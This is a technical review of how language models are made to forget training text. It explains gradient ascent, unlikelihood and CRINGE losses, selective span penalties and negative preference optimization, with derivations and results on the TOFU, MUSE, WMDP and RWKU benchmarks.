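# Token-level credit assignment in preference-based unlearning of language models

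## How a language model is trained to forget a text

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if some part of its training data had never been there. The demand for unlearning in language models comes mostly from privacy and copyright concerns, because the models memorise personal details and passages from books. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also let people demand deletion of their data. Some researchers also want to remove hazardous knowledge, for instance about biological weapons. Retraining a large model from scratch for every request is too expensive, so researchers look for brief additional training that removes the unwanted text without affecting the rest of the model.

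Ordinary training raises the probability that a model assigns to a text, and unlearning usually works by lowering it. But most of the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text have nothing to do with the information to be removed. Credit assignment here means deciding how much to penalize each token.

### The probability of an answer

A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step it computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the model uses these probabilities to choose the next token.

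TOFU is a benchmark built on the lives of invented authors. One question is about the universities where Hina Ameen, one of these authors, studied geology. According to the twenty-five-word answer, she "completed her Bachelor's at the University of Karachi" and went on to a "Master's and Ph.D. in Geology at the University of Cambridge". *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this answer to show how few words carry the meaning.

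Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for the answer, $y_k$ for the answer's $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ for the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}p(y_k\mid x,y_{<k}),\qquad \log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_k\mid x,y_{<k}).$$

Token weighting starts from this sum of token log-probabilities, which also shows that lowering the probability of one token can make a whole answer improbable. Suppose the model gives "Karachi" a probability of 0.9 at its place in the sentence, and unlearning cuts that to 0.001 while leaving every other term unchanged. The whole answer is now 900 times less likely, and the model's English is as good as before.

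### The task and the usual loss

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) states the task in its standard form. A model has already trained on a dataset, which is split into a forget set and a retain set. The ideal outcome is the model that would have come from training on the retain set only. Retraining achieves this exactly but takes too much compute for most real models, so nearly all research concerns approximations that adjust the existing model's weights.

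The training loss then has two parts:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,R(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and training minimizes $L$. The first term lowers the log-probability of the forget set. This method is called gradient ascent (GA) because it increases the prediction loss that normal training decreases. The second term, $R$, protects everything else, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Other forget terms include negative preference optimization (NPO), which adapts a loss from preference training.

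The retain part usually takes one of two forms, and Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried both in *TOFU*. One is cross-entropy, the ordinary prediction loss, computed on retain examples. It depends only on the probability the model gives to each correct token, not on how the remaining probability is spread. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, a frozen copy taken before unlearning. It compares the two models' full next-token distributions at every position of a retain example. In the direction most work uses, it grows when the new model gives low probability to a token that the reference model gave high probability.

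The retain term works on different texts from the forget term, so it can repair damage to ordinary English only to the extent that the retain examples use the same English. Maini and colleagues wanted the computation needed for unlearning to grow only with the size of the forget set, so they drew one retain example for each forget example. This left most of the retain set unused in any one pass.

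### What a penalty does at a single token

Suppose the correct token at some position is $t$, with logit $z_t$. The softmax gives

$$p_t=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \log p_t=z_t-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Differentiating the second expression is short work. The first term contributes 1 when the logit in question is $z_t$ and nothing otherwise. The derivative of the log-sum with respect to any logit $z_v$ is $e^{z_v}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_v$. So

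$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_t}=1-p_t,\qquad \frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_v}=-p_v\quad\text{for every } v\neq t.$$

Unlearning moves against the gradient of the correct token's log-probability. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) points out that this lowers the correct token's logit in proportion to $1-p_t$, where $p_t$ is that token's probability, and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability. These changes sum to zero because the other tokens' probabilities add up to $1-p_t$.

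Suppose that after the first "University of", the model gives "Karachi" probability 0.9, "Lahore" 0.06, "Oxford" 0.03, and all other tokens 0.01 in total. A small step of size $\eta$ along the logits lowers the logit of "Karachi" by $0.1\eta$, raises that of "Lahore" by $0.06\eta$ and that of "Oxford" by $0.03\eta$, and raises those of the tens of thousands of other tokens by a combined $0.01\eta$.

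The effect on probabilities is easiest to see in a simplified case that *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) works out. If only the correct token's logit fell, the ratios among the alternatives would stay fixed, and each alternative would end up with $p_v/(1-p_t)$ once the correct token was gone. "Lahore" would go to 0.6 and "Oxford" to 0.3. In the full gradient the likelier alternatives get a bigger lift as well, so the lead of "Lahore" grows beyond that. (When the correct token is already improbable, a rare alternative can even lose probability while its logit rises, because the front-runner gains faster.)

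Gradient ascent pushes a token's logit down in proportion to $1-p_t$, which is 0.01 when the token's probability is 0.99 and 0.99 when its probability is 0.01. The push is therefore weak when the model is confident in the token and strong when the token is already unlikely. *CE-U* (2025) treats this as a defect. The push also continues however unlikely the token becomes.

A model computes all its logits from the same weights, so a training update that changes the logits at one position in one answer also shifts the model's predictions in other sentences.

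### Which words carry the secret

The same penalty has a different effect one word earlier, on the "of" in "University of Karachi". After "University", that word is close to certain for any model trained on English, whether or not its training data mentioned Hina Ameen. Lowering its probability makes other words more likely, and most of them would be bad English there. When the penalty falls on "Karachi", the words that become more likely are other places with universities. The model can then write a fluent sentence that names the wrong university, which is the intended result of unlearning.

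Plain gradient ascent treats the two positions the same. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, call this "inefficient credit assignment" because punctuation and articles come under the same optimisation pressure as the facts. In Ameen's answer, the names of the universities and the degrees are the secret. Counted in words rather than tokens, they make up five of the twenty-five (Bachelor's, Karachi, Master's, Ph.D., Cambridge), or nine if "University of" is part of each name. The other sixteen to twenty words are ordinary English, and each receives an equal share of the penalty.

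The obvious remedy gives each token its own weight $w_k$ in the forget term:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}w_k\,\log p_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k}).$$

Setting every weight to 1 recovers gradient ascent. The weights should instead reflect the distinction in *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) between forget-specific tokens, which carry the targeted information, such as names, dates and quantities, and structural tokens, which would be likely even without the forget set. With perfect labels, forget-specific tokens could get a weight of 1 and structural tokens a weight of 0. Such labels are not readily available, so most research on token weights is about finding a substitute.

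The goal of unlearning is a model that behaves as if it had been retrained without the text, which already favours treating some tokens differently from others. A model retrained without Ameen's biography would still answer in English, and because it would have seen many other authors' biographies in the same format, it would probably still write that she "completed her Bachelor's at the University of" some place. Pushing the probability of "completed her" towards zero therefore moves the model further from that goal.

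The two kinds of token aren't always easy to tell apart, though. "Hina Ameen" is a name, and names are typical forget-specific tokens, but here the question already contains it and the model only has to copy it. In another TOFU pair, which Zhang and colleagues print, the question describes a geology author born in Karachi and asks for the full name, so the name is all of the information to be forgotten. A model that never saw the biography might well guess "Cambridge" after "University of" because the place is famous. The same word can therefore need a different weight in each sentence, and a list of sensitive words isn't enough to assign the weights.

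Zhang and colleagues also show two unlearned models' outputs for the question about the geology author's name. After gradient ascent with a retain term, the model repeated the fragment "narr". After NPO with the same retain term, it produced a grammatical sentence with a different name. Both methods penalised the whole answer, so poor credit assignment can't be the only reason for the gibberish, which also depends on how strongly a method keeps lowering the answer's probability.

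### The benchmarks

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) contains 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the biographies from preset attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions, then fine-tuned models on them. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10%). Because the facts exist nowhere else, a second model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, called the retain set, can serve as the ideal for comparison, and training it takes little compute.

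*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, namely BBC news articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels, and sets six criteria for unlearning. The person asking for deletion wants the model not to copy the text verbatim, know its content or show any sign that it was trained on it. The company running the model wants it to stay useful and to handle large deletions and repeated requests.

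*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The stated aim is to lower a model's accuracy on these questions while preserving its accuracy on general tests such as MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. The score depends only on which option the model picks, not on how it words a free answer.

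*RWKU* (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning; Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 famous people as unlearning targets. It supplies only each person's name and the original model, with no forget set or retain set. Jin, Cao and colleagues suggest having the original model write about the person and using that text as the forget set. They then test with 13,131 probes about the targets, more than half of them adversarial prompts, and 11,379 probes about closely related knowledge that the model should keep.

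Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, identify TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the most cited and most used unlearning benchmarks. They also note a difference in set-up that affects how to interpret the results. TOFU and MUSE first fine-tune the model on the knowledge to be forgotten, whereas WMDP and RWKU start from existing models, which may have learned the facts from thousands of documents.

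### What the scores compute

Forget quality is TOFU's measure of how close an unlearned model has come to the retrained one. It rests on the truth ratio, computed for each question $q$ in the forget set:

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

The denominator uses a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer, because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the original wording. The numerator averages over five false answers $\hat a$ that keep the same template, and the exponents correct for length. The false answers share most of their structural tokens with the true one, so the effects of those tokens largely cancel, and the ratio mainly measures the probability the model assigns to wrong facts relative to right ones.

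A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retrained model's by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the p-value of that test. A high value means the test detects no significant difference between the two distributions. Maini and colleagues report a forget quality of about $2\times10^{-19}$ for Llama-2-7B on the 10% split before any unlearning.

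Model utility measures how well the model keeps the knowledge it was not meant to forget. It combines three measures (the probability of the correct answer, the word overlap between the correct answer and the model's own, and a rescaled truth ratio) on three sets of questions, about the retained authors, real authors and world facts. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores, which drops sharply if any one of them is close to zero. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.71 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

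The overlap measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that two texts share. MUSE uses it to measure both verbatim copying and knowledge. The credit assignment problem also affects this measure. An answer that wrongly places Ameen in Lahore and Oxford still matches nearly all of the original sentence, so it scores high, as though the model had remembered. Dorna and colleagues tested how well ROUGE separates 30 models trained on the TOFU facts from 30 that were not. It scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

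Much of the work on token weights therefore reports extraction strength (ES). Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, adapted it from research on memorisation. One feeds the model the question plus the first $k$ tokens of the answer and finds the smallest $k$ from which it completes the rest exactly, always choosing the likeliest token. Then

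$$\text{ES}=1-\frac{k}{|y|}.$$

If the model needs the first ten of Ameen's twenty-five words before it can finish the sentence, the ES score is 0.6. Low scores are good on the forget set and high scores on the retain set. Wang and colleagues compared candidate metrics by attacking unlearned models with jailbreak prompts, probes of their internal layers, brief retraining and noise in the target text. They then checked whether scores before and after each attack still corresponded, and ES was the most robust overall. Yang and colleagues prefer ES to forget quality and model utility for the same reason. It also doesn't require a retrained model.

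The weakness of ES is that it requires an exact match. A model that has lost only the last word, "Cambridge", scores 0 on this answer even though it still gives Karachi and all three degrees. A model that swaps "at the" for "from the" near the end also scores close to 0, although it has forgotten nothing. An ES near zero therefore shows that the model no longer reproduces the whole sentence, but not that the facts are gone. For this reason, Yüce and colleagues use ES only to tune their methods and use a language model that judges the answers' meaning for the final scoring.

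## Token penalties and gradient ascent, 2019 to early 2024

Researchers began penalising unwanted text in 2019, when dialogue models were sometimes abusive and text generators got stuck in loops. Those early methods already penalised chosen words. In 2022, researchers applied the same idea to unlearning, but penalised every token of a sequence.

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, began by penalizing whole replies. They wrote a list of 500 malicious sentences, such as "you are stupid", and searched for inputs that made a dialogue model likely to produce them. Then they lowered the log-probability of each such sentence and mixed in ordinary training on good replies, which amounts to gradient ascent with a retain term. This also made common words in the malicious sentences improbable in normal conversation, so they exempted six common words and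 the end-of-sentence marker. In "i hate you", for example, only "hate" was then penalized. On one dataset, the share of listed sentences that they could trigger fell from 16.4% to zero. On a second list of similar sentences, not used in training, it fell from 12.6% to 2%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 59.5 to 60.4.

### Unlikelihood training

A few months later, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, worked on repetition. A model trained in the usual way, and made to choose the likeliest word each time, would write "Spanish, Italian, Spanish, Italian" and then "Portuguese" without end. Their remedy names a set $C_t$ of negative candidates at each position $t$, tokens that should not come next, and adds a loss on their probabilities:

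$$L_{\text{UL}}=-\sum_{c\in C_t}\log(1-p_c).$$

The candidates are the words that have already appeared in the passage, except the actual next word. Training also keeps the ordinary prediction loss.

To see how hard this loss pushes, take a single candidate with probability $p$ and logit $z$. The softmax gives $\partial p/\partial z=p(1-p)$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\big[-\log(1-p)\big]=\frac{1}{1-p}\cdot p(1-p)=p.$$

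Training therefore lowers the candidate token's logit in proportion to the token's probability, so the decrease approaches zero as the token becomes less likely. The other logits rise by the same total amount, each in proportion to its own token's probability.

Welleck and colleagues tested the loss on Wikipedia text. In the baseline model's continuations, 44% of four-word sequences were repeats, against 0.6% in human writing. Unlikelihood training reduced this to 28%. In a second stage of only 1,500 updates, the model wrote its own continuations and the loss penalised the tokens inside repeated phrases, which cut the figure to 6%. Welleck and colleagues call this stage "sequence-level", although it still penalises individual tokens. Perplexity rose from 25.6 to 26.7. In a test that used a different search method for choosing words, crowdworkers preferred the final model's text to the baseline's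 in 82% of comparisons.

Choosing the tokens was easy for repetition because a program can find repeated tokens by counting. There is no similar way to find the word responsible for a contradiction. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) applied the unlikelihood loss to self-contradictory dialogue using datasets that labeled entire utterances.

### Setting a token against an alternative

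Unlikelihood lowers one token without controlling which others gain. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, chose the gainer explicitly. For each token of a bad reply, their method looks at the model's few likeliest alternatives, samples one according to its probability, and compares the two logits. With $z_-$ for the unwanted token and $z_+$ for the alternative, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CRINGE}}=\log\!\big(1+e^{z_--z_+}\big).$$

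Its derivative with respect to $z_-$ is $p_-/(p_-+p_+)$, the unwanted token's share of the pair's combined probability. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.9 to "Karachi" and 0.06 to "Lahore", and the method samples "Lahore". The logit of "Karachi" falls in proportion to 0.94, the logit of "Lahore" rises by the same amount, and all other logits stay the same. If the probability of "Karachi" later drops to 0.01 and that of "Lahore" rises to 0.6, the derivative is less than 0.02.

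Adolphs and colleagues trained a chatbot of 400 million parameters on safe and unsafe replies. A classifier rated 59.4% of the original model's replies to toxic prompts as safe. Unlikelihood training raised this to 86.7% and the CRINGE loss to 94.5%, without reducing quality in ordinary conversation. Repeating the process on the model's own labelled replies raised it to 99.9%, although the same classifier both labelled those replies and scored the result. The CRINGE models also scored better on a separate toxicity detector.

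However, the labels covered whole replies. The CRINGE loss selects an alternative to "the" just as it does to an insult, so it determines where the probability should go at each position but not which positions should be penalized.

### Gradient ascent on whole sequences

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied the penalty to unlearning by reversing the sign of the ordinary training loss on every token of the text to be forgotten. They criticized an older privacy method, cleaning the training data, because it assumes that private information is easy to identify, while people disagree about what is private. This may explain why they did not select tokens, since penalizing the whole text avoids having to decide which parts are private.

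The push of gradient ascent, $1-p$, grows as the token is forgotten, while that of unlikelihood shrinks.

| Probability of the token, $p$ | Push under unlikelihood, $p$ | Push under gradient ascent, $1-p$ | Ratio of the two, $p/(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | about 0.01 |

The last column has a simple meaning. Differentiating $-\log(1-p)$ with respect to the model's weights gives $\frac{p}{1-p}$ times the derivative of $\log p$, so unlikelihood is gradient ascent with a token weight of $p/(1-p)$. It is an early case of saturation weighting, which lowers a token's weight as its probability falls. (*CE-U* arrived at the same logit gradient in 2025 by training the model towards its own distribution with the unwanted token removed.)

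A penalty that weakens as a token's probability falls doesn't solve credit assignment by itself. The "of" in "University of Karachi" may have a probability of 0.99, so unlikelihood applied to the whole answer would at first penalize it more than almost any other word.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because its loss on a token with probability $p$ is $\log p$, which falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Cutting the probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the loss by 4.6, as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.01, even though in practice the model had already stopped producing the token at 0.01. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) attributes the gibberish that such models write, even when a retain term encourages legible text, to this lack of a bound. Cha and colleagues later proposed a bounded replacement, the inverted hinge loss, which, like the CRINGE loss, favours a few likely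 alternatives to the unwanted token.

Jang and colleagues used an external stopping criterion, training until the model could reproduce the target text no better than comparable text it had never seen. They made GPT-Neo models forget memorised 200-token passages, 32 at a time. The largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, predicted 93.4% of the target tokens correctly before unlearning and 31.0% afterwards. Its average accuracy on nine language tests fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%, and its score on four dialogue tasks fell from 11.5 to 11.1.

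The smaller models did worse, mainly at writing. At 1.3 billion parameters, the test average barely changed (49.8% to 49.7%), but the dialogue score fell from 11.5 to 8.5. At 125 million, the dialogue score fell from 9.4 to 2.6. Multiple-choice tests can evidently miss damage to a model's writing.

The damage also depended on the amount and kind of text forgotten. Forgetting 128 passages at once substantially damaged models of every size, but forgetting the same passages in four successive batches of 32 did almost no damage. When the 1.3-billion-parameter model forgot eight passages from a single source, it lost 0.4 points of average accuracy if the source was company emails and 4.5 if it was patent backgrounds. Jang and colleagues observed that forgetting structured material, such as code and lists of emails, tended to do less damage than forgetting plain English prose. This fits the credit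 assignment problem, since prose is full of words the model needs elsewhere, but they did not test that explanation.

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, extended gradient ascent to harmful answers. They computed the loss only on the answer, which they found much more effective than penalising the prompt as well. In a first trial of plain gradient ascent on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the loss on the harmful answers passed 60 after about 200 batches, but the model still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000 batches it answered harmful prompts with blank space or nonsense, and it also gave nonsense replies to ordinary questions.

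The high loss applied only to the recorded answers. A model can make one insult practically impossible and still be able to produce many others. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026), which still treats gradient ascent as the simplest baseline, reports a similar gap in small image classifiers. Unlearning methods that reached the same loss on the forget set could behave very differently from one another and from a retrained model.

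Yao and colleagues' full method therefore adds two terms. One trains the model to answer harmful prompts with unrelated text, and the other keeps its predictions on normal prompts close to the original model's. On the same model, the share of harmful answers fell from 47% to 6%. Without the first term, it fell to 1%, but most of the answers were a single repeated character. Yao and colleagues accepted this, arguing that nonsense was the best outcome they could expect because they had only examples of bad answers. That standard is reasonable for stopping harm but poor when the goal is to imitate a model that was never trained on the text.

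### Replacing the words of Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, rejected the reversed loss because it can damage the model's understanding of ordinary language. They argued that if the books contained the line "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising "Harry" would mostly teach the model to forget what "my name is" means. And where the text names Harry's best friends, lowering the probability of "Ron" would just raise that of "Hermione". They wanted instead to give the model a positive target, the word it would predict if it had never read the books.

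They estimated that word in two ways. First they trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it became more of a Harry Potter expert. Words whose logits rose in this reinforced copy probably came from the books, so the method subtracts the increase:

$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}}\big).$$

Here each $v$ is a vector of logits, $\alpha$ was 5, and ReLU sets negative differences to zero. For the second estimate, GPT-4 produced a dictionary of about 1,500 distinctive expressions with neutral substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". Eldan and Russinovich ran the original model on the text with these substitutes and used its predictions in place of $v_{\text{baseline}}$ in the formula. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on the original text, with the top-scoring generic word as the label at each position.

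This scheme does not penalize any position. At an ordinary word, the label is usually what the model would have predicted anyway, so training changes little. But a repeated name needs different treatment from its first appearance. In "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", plain substitution would teach the model to complete the quotation with "Jon", so Eldan and Russinovich left repeated appearances of a dictionary term out of the loss.

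They applied the method to Llama-2-7B, a chat model from Meta. A score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Scores on common benchmarks fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.557 on HellaSwag and from 0.440 to 0.414 on the harder ARC science questions. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model described a British actor, writer and director. Both ingredients were necessary, because the reinforced copy alone barely reduced familiarity, and the dictionary alone reduced it as much only by lowering benchmark scores further.

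After unlearning, the model still listed Hogwarts among fictional schools and completed a sentence with the books' insult "Mudblood". Eldan and Russinovich published the model and invited others to attack it, and *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) replied that removing Harry Potter is harder than they had reported. The method depends on distinctive vocabulary, and Eldan and Russinovich doubted it would carry over easily to non-fiction.

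### Penalising only the sensitive spans

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Forgetting*, returned to gradient ascent but applied it only to parts of the text. Their method, SEUL, sums the log-probabilities only over chosen spans, so tokens inside a span have a weight of 1 and all others have a weight of 0. They were partly motivated by a possible attack in which someone mixes common knowledge into personal data and then demands its deletion. To simulate this, they added the sentence "Trump is the 45th president of the United States" to every text in the forget set. The model could no longer complete the sentence after gradient ascent on the full text, but it still could after SEUL.

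Later papers describe SEUL's choice of spans differently. The main results in the original paper use an automatic rule that needs no outside labels. The rule selects tokens whose log-probability under the original model is below a threshold, which can be the text's average log-probability, and fills small gaps between selected tokens. ChatGPT also labelled sensitive spans, but those labels were used to score the methods and to train one comparison model.

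The rule is based on the assumption that private details are rare in training data and therefore hard to predict. But a detail that the model has memorized has a high probability, so the rule can miss the private details most likely to leak. On 50 texts, the rule covered 72.0% of the spans that people had marked as sensitive, close to ChatGPT's 75.1%, but it selected 13.7% of the text, whereas people had marked 3.1%.

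Even so, it protected the models' writing. All the runs below forgot 32 passages and stopped at the forgetting thresholds of Jang and colleagues.

| Model and measure | Original | Full gradient ascent | SEUL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M, dialogue score | 7.4 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-Neo 125M, dialogue perplexity | 43.6 | 539.1 | 179.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, dialogue score | 13.2 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, dialogue perplexity | 9.0 | 21.0 | 16.3 |
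| Mistral-7B, dialogue score | 14.1 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| Mistral-7B, dialogue perplexity | 9.1 | 19.8 | 17.0 |

The benefit was largest in the smallest model, and on Mistral-7B full gradient ascent kept the better dialogue score. SEUL also left all five models tested less able to predict the sensitive tokens, so it did not protect ordinary words by forgetting less. Using ChatGPT's better span labels lowered perplexity in the smallest model from 179.8 to 102.4, still more than twice the original figure. SEUL still applied gradient ascent's loss to the chosen tokens, and that loss pushes harder as unlearning proceeds.

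SEUL was still used as a baseline in 2026. In April 2024, Zhang and colleagues took the opposite approach to SEUL, keeping the penalty on the whole answer and changing the loss to prevent the rapid decline under gradient ascent that they named "catastrophic collapse".

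## One weight for the whole response: negative preference optimization, 2024

Negative preference optimization (NPO) multiplies the gradient of a whole answer by a single number, which shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. The number comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training chat models on people's choices between answers.

### Direct preference optimization

Developers often show people two answers to the same question and record which one each person prefers. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model to earn a high reward. A penalty on its KL divergence from a reference model limits how far it can drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, eliminated the need for a separate reward model.

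Write $g(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The language model that strikes the best balance between the two has a known form,

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{g(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$g(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

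Any language model therefore implies a reward for every answer, up to a term that depends only on the question. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices, says that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The terms in $Z(x)$ cancel in this difference. Write $r$ for an answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. Making the recorded choices as likely as possible then means minimizing

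$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\log r_w-\beta\log r_l)\big].$$

The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It multiplies both changes by $\beta\,\sigma(\beta\log r_l-\beta\log r_w)$, which is large while the model ranks the rejected answer higher and falls towards zero once the preferred answer is well ahead. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model can degenerate. Each pair has a single weight, shared by all the tokens of both answers.

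### Dropping the preferred answer

A forget set supplies only the rejected half of each pair. One can fill in the other half with "I don't know", and Zhang and colleagues tried this as a baseline, but the resulting models also tended to profess ignorance of common knowledge. For NPO they simply deleted the preferred answer from the loss. What remains inside is $-\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)$, which equals $\log(1+r^\beta)$, and with a factor in front the loss is

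$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+r^{\beta}\big)\Big],\qquad r=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

With the preferred answer deleted, $Z(x)$ no longer cancels, so the loss no longer measures how likely a recorded choice was. DPO would give the same loss, apart from the constant factor, if every forget example came with an imaginary preferred answer whose probability never changed. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, call the deletion heuristic. The case for NPO therefore depends on how its gradient behaves.

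Differentiating $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)$ with respect to $\log r$ gives $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The reference model is frozen, so $\log r$ and $\log p_\theta$ have the same gradient, and

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[W\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}.$$

NPO is gradient ascent with a weight $W$ on each answer. Before the first update, the model and the reference model are identical, so $r=1$, $W=1$ and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. $W$ approaches zero as the answer becomes much less likely than it was under the reference model. The NPO loss cannot fall below zero, while the gradient ascent loss has no lower bound.

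The parameter $\beta$ sets how far an answer's probability must fall before the penalty has little effect. For $W$ to drop to 0.1, $r^\beta$ must drop to 1/19, which means the answer must become 19 times less likely at $\beta=1$ and $19^{10}$ (about six trillion) times less likely at $\beta=0.1$. The second drop is less extreme than it sounds because the probability of a whole answer is a product of many token probabilities.

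As $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. For small $\beta$, $r^\beta=e^{\beta\log r}$ is close to $1+\beta\log r$, so

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)\approx\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(2+\beta\log r\big)\approx\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2+\log r.$$

The first term is a large constant, so it has no gradient. The second is $\log p_\theta-\log p_{\text{ref}}$, where only $\log p_\theta$, the gradient ascent loss, depends on the weights being trained.

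### Linear and logarithmic divergence

Zhang and colleagues first ran gradient ascent alone on TOFU's 5% task. Model utility soon fell to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too, because a model that writes gibberish is as unlike a retrained model as one that has forgotten nothing. On the 1% task, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth update, with or without a retain term, and then declined sharply. They found no pattern in when to stop training to avoid this decline.

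*Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning* attributes the collapse to how fast gradient ascent moves away from the original model. Its theorem compares the gradient ascent and NPO losses in logistic regression, a simple two-label classifier, trained by plain gradient descent on the forget set alone. It assumes that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions and that the examples' inputs are nearly at right angles. The distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$ under gradient ascent, but only like $\log t$ under NPO.

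A single example shows why. Let $m$ be how far training has lowered the log-odds of the label to be forgotten. Once the label is improbable, $1-p$ is close to 1 and gradient ascent lowers the log-odds by about the same amount at every step, so $m$ grows linearly. NPO multiplies that step by $W$, which is roughly proportional to $e^{-\beta m}$, so

$$\frac{dm}{dt}\approx c\,e^{-\beta m},\qquad m(t)\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+c\beta t).$$

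The slowdown sets in when $m$ reaches about $1/\beta$. After that, ten times as many steps add only $2.3/\beta$ to $m$.

The theorem describes how far the model's parameters move, but not how much useful knowledge the model loses. Each example in it also has only one label to predict, equivalent to a one-token answer, so weighting each answer is the same as weighting each token. The theorem therefore doesn't show how a penalty should be divided among the tokens in a sentence.

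Zhang and colleagues also checked the prediction by training a small classifier on artificial data, with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep. Nearly every method, including gradient ascent, came close to the retrained model on the forget set within the first 1,200 of 2,000 steps. But on the retain set, gradient ascent kept moving away from the retrained model, even with a retain term. With NPO and a retain term, that gap grew slowly and levelled off.

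### Results on TOFU

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat, ten passes over the forget set and five random seeds. Zhang and colleagues count a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. On the 1% task, several older methods passed that threshold and NPO scored nearly perfectly. On the 5% task, only versions of NPO passed. On the 10% task, only NPO with a retain term both passed and kept most of the model's utility.

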